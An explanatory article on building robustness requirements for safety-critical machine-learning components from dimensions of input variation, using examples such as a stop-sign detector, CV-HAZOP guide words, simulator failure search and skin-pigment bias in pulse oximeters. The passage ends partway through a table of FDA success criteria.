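# Using dimensions of input variation to define robustness requirements

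## What does it mean to base a robustness requirement on input variation?

A robustness requirement specifies the range of conditions over which a machine-learning component must perform its task well enough. Safety engineers write such requirements for components whose mistakes can injure people, such as software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images or marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. They often start by listing the features that will vary across real inputs, such as rain, darkness, a patient's skin tone or dirt on a lens. They then give each feature a range and require acceptable performance across all the ranges.

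Such a list is needed because of how developers build these components. For example, a car with a forward-facing camera may have to recognise stop signs. Nobody can write rules that pick out a stop sign from the roughly six million colour values in one high-definition frame. Developers instead collect images, have people mark the signs in them, and fit a model that reproduces the marks. The marked images are the training data. The model is useful only if it also works on new images, which it usually does when they resemble the training images. But if the developers took all their photographs on dry summer days, the training data contain no information about fog, and a good score on more photographs from such days doesn't show whether the model works in fog.

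The input space of the detector is every image it could receive in use. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of methods for showing that machine-learning components are dependable, distinguishes images that arrive in normal operation, images that arrive when another part of the system has failed, and images that an attacker prepares. Nobody can test every possible input. Even a small greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, allows 256^65,536 different inputs, a number with about 158,000 digits. Almost all of them look like random noise, but there are still far too many images that a car might encounter to list, so engineers describe them by their features.

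A performance requirement sets a measure and a threshold for how well a component must do its task, such as "find at least 95 of every 100 stop signs". It doesn't specify the conditions in which those signs appear. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector finds 98% of signs in clear weather and 60% in fog. The same detector meets the 95% threshold if fewer than about 8% of the test images are foggy, and fails it if more are. A robustness requirement specifies the conditions over which the threshold must hold.

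*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) makes both performance and robustness requirements compulsory. AMLAS is a six-stage process from the University of York for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. In its pedestrian detector example, one performance requirement is to detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and one robustness requirement is to perform as required in the defined range of lighting conditions. The robustness requirement has no threshold of its own and uses the one in the performance requirement.

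Because of that dependence, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma et al., 2025) argues that engineers should combine the two in a single form, with a performance requirement followed by an explicit set of conditions in which it must hold. This is a position paper without test results, but the logic is hard to fault, because a threshold is ambiguous unless its conditions are stated, and a system cannot fail a requirement that lists only conditions.

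### From operating conditions to cells

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. The term comes from automated driving, and the European aviation regulator EASA has since adapted it to machine-learning components, where it includes "environmental, geographical, and/or time-of-day restrictions." Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers can define an ODD at the system level, in terms of speed, position and weather, or at the input level, in terms of brightness, contrast and the objects in the picture. The boundaries at the two levels do not always match. For example, fog of the same density produces quite different images at noon and under headlights.

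The ODD also differs from the training data. Dario and colleagues note that, in theory, neither has to contain the other, but they draw the training distribution inside the ODD because safety authorities recommend that developers specify the ODD first and then collect data to represent it. The part of the ODD outside the training distribution matters most for robustness. For the detector trained on summer photographs, this part includes foggy roads. The car will drive on them, and nobody knows yet how well the detector works there.

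To make an ODD testable, engineers break it into dimensions of variation. A dimension is a feature that varies between inputs and may affect the component's output, such as fog density. Engineers divide each dimension into levels, such as none, low, medium and high. A cell is a combination of one level from each dimension, such as high fog, no rain, dark, and sign half hidden. Shahbeigi and colleagues treat each cell as a distinct subset of the operating context that a tester can examine separately.

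### Three sources of variation

AMLAS offers a short list of places to look for dimensions. In a note to the stage on requirements, Hawkins and colleagues name three:

- variation within the domain, such as differences between patients of different ethnicity;
- variation due to external factors, which takes in the limits of sensing technologies as well as environmental phenomena;
- variation that follows from the known failure modes of the technologies used.

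The first source is the easiest to overlook, because nothing unusual is happening. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a study of a pedestrian detector, varied the size of the pedestrian and found that the detector failed systematically for children. The study counted this as a violation of the requirement, because the assumptions about who would be on the road included children. Another experiment varied the weather, which belongs to the second source, and detection degraded in fog. The study traced this to a mismatch between the training data and foggy conditions, and concluded that the ODD had also not specified its assumptions about visibility precisely enough.

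The third source covers equipment that breaks, ages or malfunctions in ways its makers already know about. Examples from Shahbeigi and colleagues include misaligned lenses, ageing electronics, an unstable power supply and electromagnetic interference. Engineers can foresee these from the system's design before any images exist.

The three sources overlap. Glare is the clearest case. A low sun is part of the environment, but it spoils the image by saturating the camera's sensor, which is a limit of the technology; another sensor might lose no detail in the same sunlight. Shahbeigi and colleagues list "sensor saturation" under the environment. Problems on the lens are equally hard to classify. Under the rule in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a fly on the lens belongs to normal operation, because it comes from the environment, and a cracked lens belongs to system failure, although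 both may appear in the image as a dark blotch over the stop sign.

This overlap does little harm when the list is used to find dimensions, because a dimension that turns up under two prompts needs only one entry. But a test result is harder to interpret when a single setting combines two sources. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested detectors on a stop sign in a driving simulator whose precipitation setting adds puddles, falling rain and water droplets on the camera together. If a detector misses the sign at a high setting, the result alone does not show whether the falling rain or the water on the lens caused the miss, and so whether the remedy is more training images or perhaps a lens wiper.

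### The stop-sign detector of Paterson and colleagues

The fullest published example of the approach is a stop-sign detector, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use to explain all of AMLAS in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. AMLAS is intended for this sort of component. It focuses on offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before release, and Paterson and colleagues specify that they mean traditional components such as image classifiers rather than generative models such as large language models.

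In the example, a video camera feeds frames to the detector. For each frame the detector draws boxes around objects and then assigns a class to each box. Its results update a database of objects near the car, and a separate decision component works the brakes and the steering. The safety requirements therefore begin with the car. Engineers first settle how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They combine this with the number of signs the car will pass in that distance, which gives a tolerable chance of missing any single sign. Since the detector gets many frames of each sign, they can then work out how many of those frames it has to get right. The result is three safety requirements on the detector:

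- SR1: it must correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign on the route where none exists must be below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The 80 metres in SR1 reflect the car's maximum speed and its worst braking in adverse road conditions. Vassilev and colleagues give the stopping distance in metres as *sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*), where *s* is the speed in kilometres per hour, *r* is the reaction time in seconds and *f* is the friction coefficient. At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and about 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). On the same wet road, 80 metres are enough to stop from about 39 miles per hour. Rain makes the sign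 harder to recognise and also means that the car must recognise it from farther away.

SR2's 1% limit is workable only because the decision component weighs many frames before it brakes. At 30 frames a second, a detector right at the limit would report a sign that isn't there about once every three seconds on average, and a car that braked each time would be unusable.

These requirements are stated in metres and frames, but developers score an object detector on labelled images. Paterson and colleagues therefore translate all three into one performance requirement, MLR1, which says that the detector's mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90. The detector assigns a confidence to every box, and the user sets the minimum confidence for a box to count. Precision is the share of counted boxes that contain a stop sign, and recall is the share of real stop signs that get a counted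 box. Raising the minimum usually increases precision and lowers recall. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all cut-offs as a number between 0 and 1. The "mean" is taken over object classes, and MLR1 has only one.

A predicted box counts as holding the sign if its intersection over union with the true box passes a chosen limit, which MLR1 does not specify. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if both boxes are 40 pixels square and the predicted box is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, so the ratio is 0.6.

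Translating three requirements into one number is the weakest step in the example. Two detectors can both score 0.90 while one misses more signs and the other raises more false alarms, and those errors matter differently for SR1 and SR2. Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 against relying on a single measure. Paterson and colleagues accept that the threshold needs a justification. To provide one, the developers would have to estimate real distances from their images and show that a detector that satisfies MLR1 also satisfies SR1 to SR3.

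The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the detector must achieve the mean average precision required by MLR1 over the following features and levels. Paterson and colleagues would have domain experts help choose these features and levels.

| Category | Feature | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Weather | Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Lighting | Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
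| Lighting | Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Environment | Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Environment | Damage | none, minor, severe |

Six dimensions with three or four levels each already make 1,728 cells, and MLR2 does not define "low" fog or specify whether 0.90 must hold in every cell or only on average. The table also covers the three sources in AMLAS unevenly, since nearly everything in it is an external factor. Damage might count as variation within the domain if it means damage to the sign. No row covers a known failure of the camera, although the same paper names sensor noise as a kind of variation to consider. Paterson and colleagues call these potential features and say that a real safety case would have to justify the set. They also describe the whole example as illustrative. They trained no detector to meet the figures of 95%, 80 metres and 0.90, which show the form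 of a requirement and are not recommended values.

### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the set of changes under which it must stay stable. MLR1 and MLR2 follow the same division. For the stop-sign detector, MLR1 specifies the aspect of performance and the table specifies the changes. A claim that a system is "robust" cannot be checked unless it specifies both, so *Lost in Vagueness* rejects phrases such as "robust to dissimilar inputs".

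The choice of performance measure depends on which errors do the most harm. A filter that selects safe videos for children should favour precision, because wrongly excluding a harmless video does little harm and letting a harmful one through does a lot. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept false alerts and favour recall. A threshold on the wrong measure would keep the wrong aspect of performance stable, however many conditions the tests covered.

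To show how much the second half can vary, Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers. Both studies used the same general kind of neural network and the same performance measure, the AUROC, which captures how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases across all possible cut-offs. In one study, researchers trained a classifier to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides and subjected it to six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American images as well. Because the two studies varied the inputs differently, either classifier could pass its own study's test and fail the other's.

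The tuberculosis test concerns natural variation, which arises in use without anyone intending it. The kidney-cancer test concerns adversarial variation, in which somebody changes the input to mislead the model. Requirements built from dimensions and levels address natural variation. Authors use the word "adversarial" loosely. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to a tree, a pole and a parked ambulance, as well as to graffiti and a texture patch meant to degrade the detector. Under the stricter definition, the tree, the pole and the ambulance are ordinary obstructions and belong in the obscuration row of the stop-sign table. Casual graffiti fits under damage. The patch fits nowhere in the table, and adding a row for it would not help much, since an attacker can search for a change the table omits.

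## How are the dimensions found?

Paterson and colleagues left the choice of features for the stop-sign detector to domain experts, and AMLAS lists three sources of variation but gives no procedure for searching them. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the published methods for writing such requirements and called the lack of detailed guidance a significant gap. They also concluded that full specification is impractical, partly because a concept such as "pedestrian" has no exact definition. In one experiment they describe, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Shahbeigi and Hawkins therefore favour partial specification, in which engineers state the key requirements and leave room for uncertainty. A list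 of dimensions is a partial specification, and its quality depends on how the engineers searched for the dimensions.

People writing robustness requirements can start from a standard catalogue of operating conditions, from the physics of how an image forms, from an accident they want to prevent, or from failures they have already seen. Each starting point makes some dimensions easy to find and leaves others out.

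### Reading dimensions off an ODD taxonomy

An ODD taxonomy is a catalogue of operating conditions arranged as a tree. The current one for road vehicles, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), has three main branches. Scenery covers everything fixed in place, such as road types, junctions, tunnels and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, illumination and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle itself.

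The international standard drew on a British specification, BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), which BSI withdrew on 25 March 2025. Its replacement, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503 and leaves out the content that the ISO standard has superseded. The 2020 text still shows clearly how a branch yields a dimension. An engineer follows the branch down until it reaches a measurable quantity, then divides that quantity into levels. For example, environmental conditions lead to weather, weather leads to rainfall, and rainfall has an intensity in millimetres per hour. BSI offers these levels, among others:

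| Branch | Quantity | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Intensity in mm/h | light (below 2.5), moderate (2.5 to 7.6), heavy (7.6 to 50), violent (50 to 100), cloudburst (above 100) |
| Snowfall | Distance a person can see | light (over 1 km), moderate (0.5 to 1 km), heavy (under 0.5 km) |
| Ambient light | Illuminance in lux | day (above 2,000), low light (1 to 2,000), night (below 1) |

These are more useful than the "low, medium, high" in the stop-sign table, because two test teams can check whether they mean the same rain. Rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so BSI also requires the time interval and area over which the intensity is averaged.

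The ODD of the particular system then limits the range. In one example from the 2020 text, an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the ODD allowed rain up to 10 mm/h, which covers no rain, light rain, moderate rain and the very bottom of the heavy band. The same ODD allows wind up to 15 m/s and light or moderate snow, but it has no entry for fog, which is in the taxonomy. The main strength of working from a catalogue is that anyone who compares the ODD with the taxonomy can spot such a gap and ask about it. BSI also requires a developer who names only a high-level attribute to comply with everything beneath it, so a claim to operate in airborne particles, without further detail, covers fog, sand, smoke and volcanic ash.

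The taxonomy's weaknesses come from its purpose, which is to describe where a whole vehicle can drive. BSI treats all attributes as equally important, so the tree doesn't show that fog matters more to a camera than the number of lanes does. Some of the units also suit people better than sensors. Snow levels depend on human sight, and BSI notes that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, which excludes radar.

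Other dimensions have no branch at all. The 2020 text classifies road signs by type, how long they operate and whether their message changes, but has no attribute for a damaged sign, which is one of the six features in the stop-sign table. It lists vulnerable road users without distinguishing children from adults. The scope of the new guide, in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes extra attributes for vulnerable road users and types of motor vehicle, which suggests that BSI found the ISO tree not detailed enough in these areas. ISO 34503 covers conditions inside the vehicle only in an optional annex, so engineers need another tool, such as a parameter diagram, for sensor faults. ISO states that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or event where a vehicle operates.

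A checklist can also easily miss dependencies between attributes. For example, a developer might allow motorway driving only in dry weather, but separate rows for motorways and rain cannot express that condition. BSI recommends written statements for such cases.

### Guide words along the path of light

In guide-word analysis, analysts follow the signal from the light source into the software. At each point, they go through a fixed set of words for ways something can deviate from what the designers expected. The method, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), came to software from the chemical industry. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied it to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), in what they believed was its first extensive use there. They preferred it to other risk analyses because it works for systems that analysts know little about at the start.

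They began with a model of how information reaches a vision program. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, strikes one or more objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard, in their sense, is anything along this path that loses information. They divided the path into seven locations:

- light sources
- the medium
- single objects
- several objects interacting
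- the camera's optics and mechanics
- the camera's electronics
- the algorithm

Next they chose a total of 52 parameters to describe the locations. The medium, for instance, has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. They then chose 17 guide words. Seven are standard in every HAZOP (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than). The other ten, such as "close or remote" and "faster or slower", deal with space and time.

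Crossing 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. Several analysts worked through the combinations separately, and at least three of the paper's authors covered each location. For each combination, they wrote down what it could mean, what the consequences would be, and whether those would make a vision system perform worse. Then they compared and discussed their answers. Some combinations meant nothing, such as "close" applied to the camera's electronics, while others had several meanings. After a year, the team had 947 distinct entries.

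One entry combines the location "object", the parameter "texture" and the guide word "no". It means that an object has no surface texture, so it looks uniform in the image. The hazard is clearest in stereo vision, where a program estimates distance using images from two cameras side by side. The program finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them; the nearer the point, the larger the shift. On a blank white wall, every point looks like its neighbours, so the program has no reliable way to match them. The entry describes one extreme of surface texture, and an engineer turns it into a dimension by setting levels from none to rich.

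Other entries concern things that no ODD taxonomy covers. When the analysts applied "where else" to the lens aperture, they identified reflections between the lenses, which can project the aperture's outline onto the image. A vision program may mistake that outline for an object.

#### The stereo-vision test

Six computer-vision experts tried out the checklist on stereo matching in indoor rooms and on roads. They judged 552 of the 947 entries not applicable and could not decide on 106 from the existing test images alone. They considered the remaining 289 relevant and looked for them in three datasets commonly used to compare stereo algorithms.

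Zendel and colleagues also had the experts outline the areas where the hazards occurred. They ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted a pixel as wrong if its estimated shift was off by more than two pixels. The last column below shows the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate over the whole image, given as a range across the six algorithms.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found | Share of 289 | Error ratio |
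|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% | 1.15 to 1.95 |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% | 1.47 to 1.97 |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% | 1.05 to 2.23 |

The three datasets together contained at most 167 of the 289 relevant hazards, assuming no hazard appeared in more than one dataset, so at least 122 appeared in none of them. Many of the missing hazards involved several light sources, the medium or the sensor, while most of those present involved overexposure, underexposure, occlusion or a lack of texture. A high score on all three datasets would therefore have been little evidence that a system could handle fog.

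All 18 error ratios are above 1. Boxes of the same size in random positions had about the same error rate as whole images, so the size of the marked areas can't explain the ratios. The KITTI figures are the least reliable, because the laser scanner that supplied the true distances covered only about 37% of the pixels inside the outlines. The scanner works poorly on the same reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces as stereo algorithms do.

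The experiment shows that experts using the checklist can identify areas where algorithms do worse. It is less clear how much the checklist helped, because no comparison group marked difficult areas without it. The checklist was more clearly useful for counting what the datasets lacked, which nobody could have done without a list.

The method has two gaps when applied to learned components. It treats a hazard as a loss of information, but a detector can fail even when no information is lost. For example, it may miss a stop sign that is in focus, well lit and fully visible if the sign's wording is unlike anything in the training images. The checklist also doesn't record how badly people could be hurt. A textureless wall and a textureless lorry across the road share the same entry, although only the lorry is likely to cause a death.

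### Tracing back from a hazard

Triggering-condition analysis starts with the injury. ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, deals with road vehicles that cause harm although nothing in them is broken. In its terms, a triggering condition is a condition in the world that sets off a hazardous weakness in the system. To find such conditions, analysts begin with a hazardous event and work backwards. For the stop-sign detector, the steps could run as follows:

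1. The car drives through a junction without stopping and hits crossing traffic.
2. This can happen if the decision component never receives a reliable report of the stop sign.
3. The detector would then have missed the sign in too many of the frames within 80 metres, which violates SR1.
4. One possible weakness is that the detector depends heavily on the sign's red colour.
5. A low sun behind the sign can turn its face into a dark silhouette, so the height and direction of the sun are candidate dimensions.

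Fault tree analysis, an older method, uses similar reasoning. As Zendel and colleagues describe it, the analyst puts a hazardous event at the root and adds causes until reaching elementary events. A car might hit the one in front if its speed is too high and its braking is insufficient. The "and" matters when finding dimensions because it marks conditions that are dangerous only in combination.

Starting from a different hazard can produce quite different dimensions. Suppose the car brakes hard for a stop sign that isn't there and the car behind runs into it, which is the hazard SR2 addresses. The detector's weakness might be that it responds to anything resembling a red octagon. The triggering conditions would then include a stop sign printed on an advertisement, painted on the back of a van or reflected in a shop window. Testing across the six features in the stop-sign table wouldn't reveal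 this problem, because they all describe conditions that can make a real sign harder to recognise, so a detector could meet MLR2 in every cell and still brake for advertisements.

Companies usually carry out the first steps long before anyone trains a model. York's companion process to AMLAS, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), has eight stages. In Shahbeigi and Hawkins's account, engineers identify hazardous scenarios in the second and pass safety requirements down to the components in the fourth. Engineers then apply AMLAS to the learned components. Shahbeigi and Hawkins stress that engineers must justify why a lower-level requirement is sufficient to achieve the higher-level one, as well as linking the two. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) addresses the same problem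 for a function that uses a learned model to detect the lane and keeps the car in its centre.

Tracing backwards has the advantage that every condition it finds is already linked to harm. Its weak point is step 4. Engineers often know a conventional sensor's weaknesses from physics or the data sheet, but they usually don't know which features a learned detector relies on, so they have to guess. They can easily imagine that a low sun would cause trouble, but they are less likely to think of an unusual background that matters to one particular model.

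### Learning from failures

Another option is to run the system, collect its failures and then look for what they have in common. *From Failure to Alignment* turns this into a repeated cycle of finding failures, analysing them and repairing either the system or the description of its domain. The researchers tried it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on an automated braking system made up of a pedestrian detector trained on a general collection of photographs and a controller that applied the brakes by fixed rules.

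A formal grammar listed the allowed actors, environments and behaviours. An evolutionary algorithm combined these into scenarios and favoured those in which the car collided, braked late or braked for no reason. Five experiments then varied selected features and held others constant.

| Feature varied | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several at once, in fixed weather | 25 | unreliable detection of adults and children |
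| Pedestrian size | not reported | children consistently missed, adults detected fairly reliably |
| Distance and crossing direction | 15 per configuration and pedestrian type | failures at short distance |
| Clothing | 15 each for adults and children | at least one late stop for a brightly dressed adult, children still unreliable |
| Fog at 50% | 5 each for adults and children | children consistently missed, adults sometimes detected late |

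The researchers sorted the failures by hand into three groups: small size, poor contrast with the surroundings, and poor visibility. In the second group, one failure to stop for an adult at short distance suggested that background clutter had confused the detector. They had not planned to vary background clutter, and this failure led them to refine the part of the domain description that covers how well a person stands out.

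A search that rewards failures will also produce absurd ones, such as fog so thick that no car should be driving in it. The study therefore separates valid failures from spurious ones. Let D(θ) be the domain under one choice of settings θ, S the system and R its requirements. A failure counts only if

D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ_valid(D(θ)) = true.

The first part means that the system fails its requirements under those settings. The second means that the settings are physically plausible and within the declared operating limits. The researchers accepted 50% fog as valid because a car could plausibly encounter it, but treated extreme fog as unrealistic. One of their repairs added explicit visibility limits to the ODD, though the paper gives no figures for them.

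Other repairs offer a rough check on whether the researchers had identified the right causes. Before any repair, the car hit the child in every run of the failing scenarios. After they retrained the detector with 1,000 labelled examples of children, collisions in normal weather fell to zero, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100%. This supports size as a dimension, but the original detector had learned from photographs and the new examples were simulated, so some of the gain may have come from training on computer-generated people. Retraining with only 50 examples had almost no effect. Another repair left the detector unchanged and made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, which reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs.

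In another repair, a doubtful diagnosis led to a new requirement. A larger detector raised mean average precision from 0.47 to 0.55 but took 7.22 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.62 for the smaller one. The researchers attributed continued late braking at short distance to this delay and added a latency threshold to the requirements. But at 30 miles per hour, a car travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Something else probably caused the late braking, possibly a dimension that is still missing.

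Failure-driven search needs a working system, so it comes late in development. It also finds only failures that the grammar allows, so the experiments could not have revealed a problem with a dog in the road or a pedestrian who falls. The researchers do not claim completeness. No actual stakeholders helped judge which failures were acceptable. The researchers also did not test whether their method finds more than an ordinary requirements process would, so there is no basis yet for preferring it to the other methods. It is probably sensible to start with the taxonomy, guide words and hazard tracing, which need no trained model, and then use failures to correct the resulting list.

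### Deciding what belongs on the list

These methods produce more candidate dimensions than any test programme could cover. A dimension belongs on the list if it could plausibly vary in use, is likely to change the component's output and is linked to harm.

Which conditions are plausible depends on where the vehicle will operate. The British taxonomy includes volcanic ash, which is a reasonable entry for a shuttle in Iceland but hardly for one in London. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will be deployed. If a city has fog and the ODD excludes it, the detector needs no performance requirement for fog, but the car still needs a safe way to stop when fog arrives. Engineers should set these limits from weather records and site surveys before they see test results, so that they can't dismiss a failure by declaring its conditions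 out of scope.

An engineer can test whether a candidate dimension changes the output by varying it across its range while keeping everything else constant. A small experiment of this kind gives much better evidence for adding a dimension than for removing one. If a detector misses the child in all five foggy runs, fog belongs on the list. If it misses none in five, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. After 15 runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 18%. Varying one feature at a time also overlooks combinations, and BSI advises developers to consider weather conditions together, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze.

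The safety requirements determine which variation is linked to harm. Distance affects every detector, but SR1 applies only within 80 metres, so missing a sign at 150 metres violates no requirement, and distances beyond 80 metres can be left out. Harm also depends on the surroundings. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one. If traffic barely changes how the sign looks, it need not be a separate dimension, but it should still affect how strict the threshold is.

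Engineers won't be able to decide on some candidates, just as the stereo experts could not settle 106 entries from their images. Keeping these on the list until a test resolves them is safer, because a dimension excluded by mistake may stay hidden until an accident, while an unnecessary one only adds some test time. Engineers should also record why they rejected each of the other candidates, so that when a new failure turns up, they can check whether someone had already considered its cause and why they dismissed it.

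## Which differences between people, sites and equipment need a requirement?

A dimension such as skin tone can need a requirement even when the overall test result shows no problem, because the people it affects may make up a small part of the test set. Suppose a program looks for a disease in 1,000 patients who all have it. It finds the disease in 873 of the 900 patients with light skin and in 70 of the 100 with dark skin. Overall it finds 94.3% of cases, which satisfies a requirement of 90%, but it misses 30% of the cases in patients with dark skin.

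A subgroup measure is the usual performance measure calculated within one group, here 97% for light skin and 70% for dark skin. The worst-group measure is the lowest of these, 70%. A gap measure compares groups by subtraction (27 percentage points) or by division (the program misses 30% of cases in dark skin and 3% in light skin, a ratio of 10). The average depends on the mix of patients, just as the stop-sign detector's score depended on the share of foggy images, and would fall to 83.5% if half the patients had dark skin.

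An NHS supplement to AMLAS, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, warns that a high score is weak evidence of performance in rare conditions if the data contain few examples of them. It recommends safety requirements for specific groups, such as ethnicities, but doesn't specify which groups or what thresholds. A regulator has tried to specify both for the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. The device is much simpler than a neural network, but it also converts a measurement into an estimate using a curve fitted to data from a limited set of people.

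### How skin pigment changes an oximeter's reading

A pulse oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and near-infrared light (940 nanometres) into a finger. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more red light when it has no oxygen attached. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the finger, so the light reaching the detector dips. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, set out the calculation. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then it divides red by infrared:

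R = (AC₆₆₀ / DC₆₆₀) / (AC₉₄₀ / DC₉₄₀)

A curve derived from experiments converts R into SpO2, the estimated percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. A higher R means less oxygen.

Dividing by the steady part removes the effect of skin exactly only if the lamp emits a single wavelength. In that case, pigment that halves the red light halves both AC and DC, and R stays the same. A red LED emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The light that reaches the blood through dark skin therefore has a slightly larger share of longer wavelengths, which oxygen-free haemoglobin absorbs less. As a result, the red dip shrinks, R falls and the reading rises. The error should grow as oxygen falls, because more of the haemoglobin is then oxygen-free.

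Two experiments support this account. Putcha and colleagues used Hampshire pigs, which have patches of dark and pale skin, to compare both skin colors with the same blood. Red-light absorption responded less to changes in oxygen in the dark skin. In a pilot study with human volunteers, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, LED readings were higher for people with dark skin than for people with light skin, and the gap grew as oxygen fell. A laser prototype, which emitted a much narrower band of light, showed almost no difference.

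### The size of the error in patients

The largest recent study in patients is *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026). It tested five fingertip models that NHS England had supplied to people with covid-19 for use at home. The participants were 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units. Staff took a reading immediately before drawing arterial blood, and a laboratory instrument then measured the blood's true saturation (SaO2). This gave 11,018 pairs of readings.

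The researchers measured skin tone with an instrument and expressed it as the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is the lightness of the skin and b* is its yellowness. A higher ITA means lighter skin. At the same true saturation, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for a patient with an ITA of −44° than for one with an ITA of 46°.

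An error of that size can matter when a decision depends on a cut-off. The NHS told home users to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below and go to an emergency department at 92% or below. Martin and colleagues therefore counted how often an oximeter read above 94% when the true value was 92% or less, which would have given a reassuring reading to a patient who needed emergency care. Depending on the oximeter model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases with a true value that low for patients with lighter skin, and in 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with darker skin.

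A simplified calculation shows how a small shift can do this. Suppose patients have a true saturation of 91% and an oximeter's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the average error is zero, about 7% of readings exceed 94%. If the oximeter reads 1.5 points too high on average, about 23% do. The standard accuracy measure, Arms, is the square root of the average squared difference between SpO2 and SaO2. The shift raises Arms only from 2.0 to 2.5, still below the usual limit of 3. Martin and colleagues found that Arms was similarly insensitive in their patients, where random error dominated it.

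When oxygen was high, the upward shift made some readings for darker skin more accurate, because all five models read too low there. It also made false alarms rarer. A requirement on false alarms alone would have favoured patients with dark skin. Missed low oxygen is the better basis for a safety requirement because it can delay treatment.

Other studies have found little or no effect. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled nine studies of one device, with over 10,000 data points. The only significant difference in average error between dark and light skin was 0.28 percentage points, at saturations of 70% to 80%. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* compared 4,030 pairs of readings from 579 patients and found no clinically significant link between error and skin pigment. These results don't contradict the English study,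 because the devices differed and an average error can hide missed cases. The English results are also limited because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the effect of pigment worse. Manufacturers therefore need to test each model, since a good or bad result for one doesn't carry over to another.

### What FDA's draft asks manufacturers to test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed such a test in January 2025. Its *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends a laboratory study in which at least 150 healthy adults undergo a controlled drop in oxygen while staff compare the oximeter's readings with blood samples. The current international standard requires only ten people, as Martin and colleagues point out, and has no rule on skin tone.

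Staff first match each participant's forehead by eye to the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten colours from light (1) to dark (10). The participants fall into three groups, 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, and each group must make up at least a quarter of the total. Each group must also be at least 40% male and at least 40% female. At least half of the darkest group must have an ITA of −50° or lower, so that the group isn't filled entirely from its lighter end. Staff also measure ITA where the sensor touches the skin. The study should collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings, spread over saturations from 70% to 100%.

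FDA recommends three success criteria:

| Measure | True saturation 70–85% | True saturation above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Arms over all participants | below 3% across the whole range | below 3% across the whole range |
| Largest difference in average error between two Monk groups | below 3.5 points | below 1.5 points |
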